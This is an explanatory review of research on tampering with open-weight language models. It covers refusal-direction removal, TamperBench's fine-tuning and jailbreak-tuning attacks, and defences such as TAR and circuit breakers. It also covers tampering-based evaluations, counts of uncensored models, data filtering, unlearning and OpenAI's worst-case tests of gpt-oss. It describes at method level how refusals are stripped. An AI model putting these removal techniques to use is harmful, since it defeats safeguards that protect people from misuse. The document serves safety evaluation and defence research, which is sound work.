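Steering seems to depend on the added vector staying in place through most of the model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), researchers added steering vectors at one layer of a Qwen model and a Llama model, then subtracted them at a later layer. In all 14 cases, the intended effect disappeared unless the vector was subtracted late in the network. The experiments tested word tasks, not refusals.

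### Baking the steering into the weights

An edit written into the weights can't be turned off with a separate setting. It comes with the rest of the model file, and ordinary software runs it without extra code.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector into many small weight edits. They score each attention head and neuron by the cosine $g$ between the steering vector and what that component writes on average. The size of the component's edit is

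$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control how large the edits are and how many components get one. With $\rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, a component that scores 0.6 gets an edit of 0.5, which strengthens its contribution. One that scores −0.4 gets −0.25, which weakens it, and one that scores 0.1 gets no edit. At equal performance on other tasks, this beat the best run-time steering method in their comparison by 17.2% on safety.

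The adversary can still change the edited weights. If the developer edited a model that was already public, the adversary can download the earlier version instead. They can also remove the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did with 13 ordinary chat models. Suppose a layer writes 2 units along that direction for a harmful request, and the developer's edit raises this to 3. Deleting everything along the direction leaves 0 in both cases, so the edit gives no protection against this attack.

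No published study seems to have tested whether an adversary can remove extra refusals that a developer has built into a model's weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* provides the closest evidence, but it tests the opposite edit, which makes models refuse less. Building this edit into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters cut their average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and answers then raised the rate to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. A second kind of training, which rewarded good replies, left it at 7%. The two runs used different data, so the results don't show which kind of training undoes more of an edit.

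Training reversed less than 1% of the edit, so the models that refused again must have learned to do so through a different mechanism. A model edited to refuse more might likewise learn to comply through a different mechanism. A developer who inspected its weights would then find the edit intact and could wrongly conclude that the model was still safe.

The researchers' other edit, which shortened answers, is more like adding refusals because it strengthens a behaviour. After the models were trained on instructions, answers stayed short in three of the five. The effect mostly disappeared in the fourth and completely disappeared in the fifth. Nobody was trying to undo the edits, so they would probably be less durable against an adversary.

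### Nine kinds of tampering

Safety fine-tuning is also in the weights, and the broadest test of how well it survives is TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open models in nine ways:

- Two methods train on openly harmful answers, either changing all the weights or using LoRA.
- One trains on harmful answers in another language.
- Three teach the model to give in to a particular kind of jailbreak, which the researchers call jailbreak-tuning.
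- Two train only on harmless text, again with all the weights or with LoRA.
- One leaves the weights alone and alters the input embeddings.

The models had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. For each of the eight training methods, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, for a total of 6,720 training runs. Among the runs that met their 10% capability floor, the researchers kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. Each model's worst case scored above 0.74.

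For example, the standard chat version of Llama 3 8B refused only 10% of harmful requests on average across the malicious kinds of tampering. Its replies scored 4.82 out of 5 for being specific and 4.75 for being convincing, which gives a StrongREJECT score of roughly 0.85.

Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack. The other results by attack type come from an earlier version of the study, which used somewhat weaker attacks and whose lowest worst-case result was 0.68. Training on harmful answers in another language did about as much damage as training on them in English. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, so an adversary with modest hardware loses little by using it. Altering embeddings had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. But each embedding attack took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so the researchers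 didn't search for the best settings and may have underestimated the attack.

Training on harmless text still tended to raise the scores, with only a small loss of ability. In the earlier version, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.34 after this training, and the versions of Llama 3 8B averaged between 0.41 and 0.62. These figures are also worst cases, so ordinary fine-tuning should usually do less damage.

Perhaps the most discouraging result is that, after malicious tampering, the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B both refused 10% of harmful requests, even though Meta never trained the base version to refuse. At 1 billion weights, the base model refused 20% and the chat model 12%. By this measure none of Meta's safety training remained, and the chat models' replies to harmful requests were slightly more specific than the base models'. The Qwen3 models kept a little more. The 4-billion-weight chat version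 refused 15% of requests and its base version 9%, but at 8 billion weights the figures were 11% and 10%.

Two StrongREJECT judges gave broadly similar results. The capability floor also seems reasonable, because when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, its scores on four other tests of ability usually fell too.

### Does size help?

Smaller models look slightly more resistant in these results, mainly because they are worse at answering. After malicious tampering, the base version of Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.76 and the 8B version 0.84. The smaller model refused 12% of the time and the larger one 10%, but the smaller model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. A larger model that loses its refusals is therefore likely to be more dangerous.

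There is no sign that refusals become harder to remove in much larger models. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals in models with up to 72 billion weights, and Zhu and colleagues used harmful training to undo most refusals in Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion. Larger models do need more expensive hardware, which may deter some people from altering or running them.

### Five defences on the same model

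For five of the 21 models, Hossain and colleagues used published weights from other teams, who had trained Llama 3 8B to be more robust. Four of the defences (circuit breakers, contrastive learning, latent adversarial training and ReFAT) made almost no difference to refusals after malicious tampering. These models refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the standard model. Before any tampering, they had kept most of their general ability, scoring 40% or more on MMLU-Pro.

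The model trained with TAR refused 38%. One of the two judges gave it an average StrongREJECT score of 0.41 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.76 for the standard model. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, partly because 22% of its answers lacked the option letter the test required. A more lenient grader raised the score to 24%, still far below the others.

That low starting score may also make TAR look more robust than it is. The test had 560 questions, so a model that starts at 18% gets about 100 right, and a run that lowers that number by more than ten breaks the 10% limit. The standard model can lose more than 20 correct answers. The search may therefore have rejected some effective attacks on the TAR model because of a few unlucky answers. Even with that limit, the TAR model's worst case was above 0.74.

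The contrastive method's results show how much these rankings depend on the test. An earlier abstract of the study called the method a leading defence. In an earlier version, its average score after malicious tampering was 0.25 lower than the standard model's, but its worst-case score was only 0.01 lower. Its score rose by at least 0.10 when the researchers allowed a 20% loss of ability instead of 10%. The revised version, which used stronger attacks, no longer calls the method a leading defence. The method's average there was 0.70 according to one judge, only 0.06 below the standard model's.

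Published models might do badly because their developers had prepared them for different attacks. To give the defences a better chance, Hossain and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings for each of two methods: a version of TAR, and Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. The tuned defences helped against a deliberately weakened attack. In a separate check on Llama 2 7B, Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after one LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03. However, that attack had little effect even without the defence, and a real adversary would not have to stop after one attempt.

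Two other defences, which Hossain and colleagues trained themselves, lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from about 40% to 8%. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Hossain and colleagues suspect that the training settings or data were at fault in at least one case. Whatever the cause, a developer has to measure how a defence affects an untampered model before asking how well it resists tampering.

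### What prompt tests miss

Prompting a model can reveal failures but can't prove the model safe, because nobody can try every prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose that developers also test their own models by tampering with them, much as engineers design a building to bear several times its expected load. They note that Meta reportedly did no tampering tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

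They first trained 64 versions of Llama 3 8B to forget hazardous biology, using eight methods, and added a TAR model that its designers had released. They tested each version against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, for the best version from some of the methods. RMU is a forgetting method that misdirects the model's activations on hazardous text. The last column is the MT-Bench conversation score before any attack.

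| Method | Before attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering (%) | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Against rerouting, the best prompt attack gained two points and tampering gained 40, so a tester who used only prompts would wrongly conclude that rerouting had almost erased the knowledge. Fine-tuning took at most 16 steps, and a single step recovered more than 25 points on six of the eight methods. TAR held up much better, but its conversation score of 1.2 meant it could barely converse.

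Che and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has tried yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute contributed a private attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might eventually achieve, even for a model that stays on the developer's own machines.

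Some milder tests were more useful for predicting vulnerability to prompts. Deleting some of the weights or fine-tuning on harmless text did less damage than harmful training, but the models damaged most by these tests also tended to be the most vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to a statistical model only modestly improved its predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

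The evidence on refusals is thinner. Che and colleagues repeated the tests on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse, including versions with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and TAR. Tampering worked on all nine, and fine-tuning again tended to work better than the best prompt attack. With so few models, the researchers found no clear evidence that success at tampering predicted success with their ordinary prompt attacks. It did correlate well with success using a private multi-turn attack, and multi-turn conversations are also where circuit breakers lost most of their advantage. All the models in the study came from Llama 3 8B, so other families may behave differently.

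### How common are altered models?

Many people have already removed refusals from open models and shared the results. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports that a search of more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face found 11,598 uncensored ones. The number added each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of these models as not suitable for all audiences.

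The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads, for a total of about 179 million. A few popular models account for much of this, since even the tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million. One person or program can download the same model many times, so the total is a poor measure of the number of users.

A later census, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), counts original models, whose makers removed the refusals, separately from repackaged copies. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published just one. About 41% of the models had 3 to 8 billion weights, a range that TamperBench covers well.

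Removing refusals required some understanding of a model's internals until a free program automated the process in late 2025. Before that, people published about 89 original models with refusals removed each month. Over the next four and a half months, they published an average of about 338 a month.

10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. New projects began appearing faster in mid-2025, around when one service made the models much easier to install and before the automated program came out. Ease of use may therefore matter more than the number of altered models.

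These counts are approximate. 10a Labs used a language model to do the sorting, and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels. The census counts repositories, so the same weights can appear more than once, and it leaves out private sharing and other model sites. Models called "uncensored" also don't answer everything. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

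### What is a delay worth?

One person can remove a model's refusals and share the result, so a defence that made removal ten times harder would keep out fewer people than it would if everyone had to do the work themselves. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, and each of the 1,055 producers in the census makes one independent attempt. About ten would succeed, and the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%. If the defence stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is still about 65%.

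Taking down an altered model doesn't reliably help. The originals in the census averaged 2.4 repackaged copies each, often on other people's accounts. One account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection, but according to 10a Labs, copies of the models remain elsewhere.

A delay could still help people who have to prepare. For example, if skilled people needed two months instead of a day to remove a new model's refusals, companies and governments would have two months to fix the software flaws the model can find. The delay would help more if the model were well ahead of anything already public, because an adversary waiting for a model no better than last year's could use an altered copy of the older one in the meantime.

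Delay also matters more when attackers are unlikely to share their work. A group that steals a model's weights may want to keep them to itself, and then nobody else benefits from its work. But a group able to steal a leading developer's weights can probably also run a few thousand steps of training.

A developer has to measure a delay before putting a value on it. If one model stops refusing after 20 training steps and another after 400, a test after 500 steps would score them the same. *TamperTest* describes a way to monitor safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and combine the results into one score, so that the second model scores better. That score would help a developer assess the risk from an adversary who works alone on a small budget, but it would be much less useful once somebody has trained the model past step 400 and published the result.

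Honest developers may gain the most from resistance to tampering. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes doesn't search thousands of settings for the one that removes the refusals, so a defence that fails in TamperBench's worst case might still protect it. The hospital might accept a defence that lowers the model's capability scores by one or two points, but it would have little use for a model that scores 18% where the standard version scores about 40%.

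## What protects an open-weight model if refusals can be removed?

Once an adversary has removed a model's refusals, the main limit on what they can get from it is what it learned in training. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous laboratory technique may still contain the explanation, and a short fine-tuning run can make the model output it. If the model never learned the technique, the adversary has to find material on it and train the model with that material.

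The two models can look the same from the outside, because neither gives the explanation. Fine-tuning can help tell them apart. Suppose a model fails 100 unrelated factual questions, and a tester trains it on the answers to 50 of them. If it can then answer many of the other 50, it probably knew those answers before the training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that Deeb and Roger ran this kind of test in 2024 on models trained to forget certain facts, and that the models recovered facts left out of the retraining.

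Leaving information out of a model's training data helps only with harms that depend on uncommon knowledge. Any model that can write a polite letter from a bank can write a phishing email, and a developer can't prevent that by leaving out a few documents.

### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could be relevant to weapons. They removed documents on the subject from the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from, and tested the resulting models on WMDP's biology questions.

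A language model first extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched all the training data for those terms, which cleared more than 90% of documents without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, could check the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

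The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. The strictest filter removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so the original test does not reliably measure knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format and showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

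The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the filtered subject, over about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout this training, which was more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breakers.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle in itself, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get. WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had no chat training, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model.

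### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented them from using it, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the answer.

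How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who has already found the right paper could read it without a model. A model might still save a novice time by explaining it. A company that keeps its weights private could use the same property by training a model without the hazardous material and connecting it to a restricted database only for users it trusts.

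### Later tests of filtering

Dropping whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text and can miss short dangerous passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford compared this method with hiding only the relevant tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

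At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

A model can still learn to refuse medical questions after medical tokens are removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which wouldn't help it distinguish harmful medical questions from harmless ones.

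Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used some of the removed documents to train against the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on removed medical documents that raised the loss $L$ instead of lowering it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights, $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression. The step makes the model worse at predicting medical text, while ordinary training continues to improve it elsewhere. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The researchers here applied RMU, the forgetting method that misdirects activations, to a model they had already filtered.

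| Protection | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the larger model last about 20 times as long as document filtering alone. But 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel, and even 2.09 million is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

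These numbers look far worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they measure something easier to recover. A model can probably get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, without learning many medical facts. The models were also much smaller, so their unfiltered counterparts would have known less medicine. In a longer test, the suppressed model was still worse than the document-filtered one at predicting correct answers to medical questions.

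Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) challenge data filtering more directly in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting such proteins and had little effect on others. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model, with 3 billion weights. Most protein sequences are public, so the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow an adversary hardly applies.

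Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 if suitable text were available. That is the price of the original fine-tuning run, which the filtered models reportedly resisted, so a full recovery could cost more. Still, ten such runs would cost less than $1,000, so the protection depends heavily on how hard the text is to get.

Filtering also works better against some harms than others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it can durably limit a model's knowledge of whole scientific fields, but not its toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They leave open whether it would work for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

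### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer with a finished model can only try to make it forget, which is called unlearning. Unlearning may leave the knowledge in place. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress the unwanted knowledge instead of removing it.

Unlearned knowledge returns at different rates, but most of the methods that Che and colleagues tested lost much of their effect after one step of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to bring the knowledge back. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models trained to forget biosecurity material regained some of it after fine-tuning on general text.

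Researchers disagree about which harmless data is most likely to restore facts a model was trained to forget. *BLUR* found that the topic mattered most, while *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure mattered more. If sentence structure matters, a customer could restore forgotten facts about one person by training the model on similarly worded questions about somebody else.

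*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that how easily a model relearns knowledge can depend on whether the new training data has the same format as the data used for unlearning. A tester who picks the wrong format could conclude that the model has lost knowledge it still has.

Rathi and Radford compared unlearning and filtering on models with 1.8 billion weights. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data as the model unlearned with RMU to match the unfiltered model on medical text, and the model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as much. Document filtering had a far smaller advantage over unlearning than in *Deep Ignorance*.

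### Testing the worst case before release

If a safeguard might not last, a developer can measure how dangerous the model would be without it. OpenAI did this before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model toward misuse and kept the resulting versions private.

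The researchers assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and more than a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving its abilities. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline, so testing only the released model would have missed this capability.

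The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. In cybersecurity, it never beat o3, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

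The researchers also compared the altered gpt-oss with open models that anyone could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The researchers had not given the other models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

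OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. This had little visible effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced this way. This is perhaps because a model can learn a subject from half the available text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it.

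Worst-case training can show that a model is dangerous but can't prove it safe, because a low score means only that this team didn't get more out of the model with the data and tools it had. Wallace and colleagues say that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that restoring the filtered documents through further pretraining might have gotten more out of the model. Most of their tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. An adversary can keep the published weights and try again when better methods appear.

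### Removable safeguards in release decisions

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release, neither of which depends on the model's refusals. The first was whether an adversary could fine-tune the larger model to the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal safety group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High".

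The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasises pretraining more. It calls filtering pretraining data one of the most durable defences. It recommends combining filtering with other defences, because users can supply the missing information and researchers don't yet know exactly which training text produces which abilities.

A developer that says it filters its training data may be removing things other than dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual content from the pretraining data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Such filtering may be worthwhile, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent a model from learning about weapons.

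Government researchers have contributed evidence on both sides, as staff at the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study. Neither paper sets rules for when a developer may publish weights.

### The arguments over releasing weights

Casper and colleagues argue that open weights support wider research and spread control of the technology among more people. They note that DeepSeek R1's release let outside researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Most of the experiments on refusal directions and tampering also needed access to the weights. If an equally capable model is already public, withholding another does little to limit what an adversary can do.

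The argument for withholding weights is strongest when a model would give many people a dangerous ability that they can't get elsewhere. Publication can't be undone, so OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b as it did an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues say people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. They also report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

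Comparing each release only with existing open models can hide a gradual rise in risk. If developers accept any model that scores no more than three points above the best public one, ten releases in a row could pass and raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. A fixed limit on capability, measured after removing the refusals, would eventually stop the series even if each step were small.

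Such a limit might only help temporarily. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so another developer could soon publish a similar model. A developer could first offer its model through its own service, watch how people use it, and fix any problems it finds before deciding whether to publish the weights.
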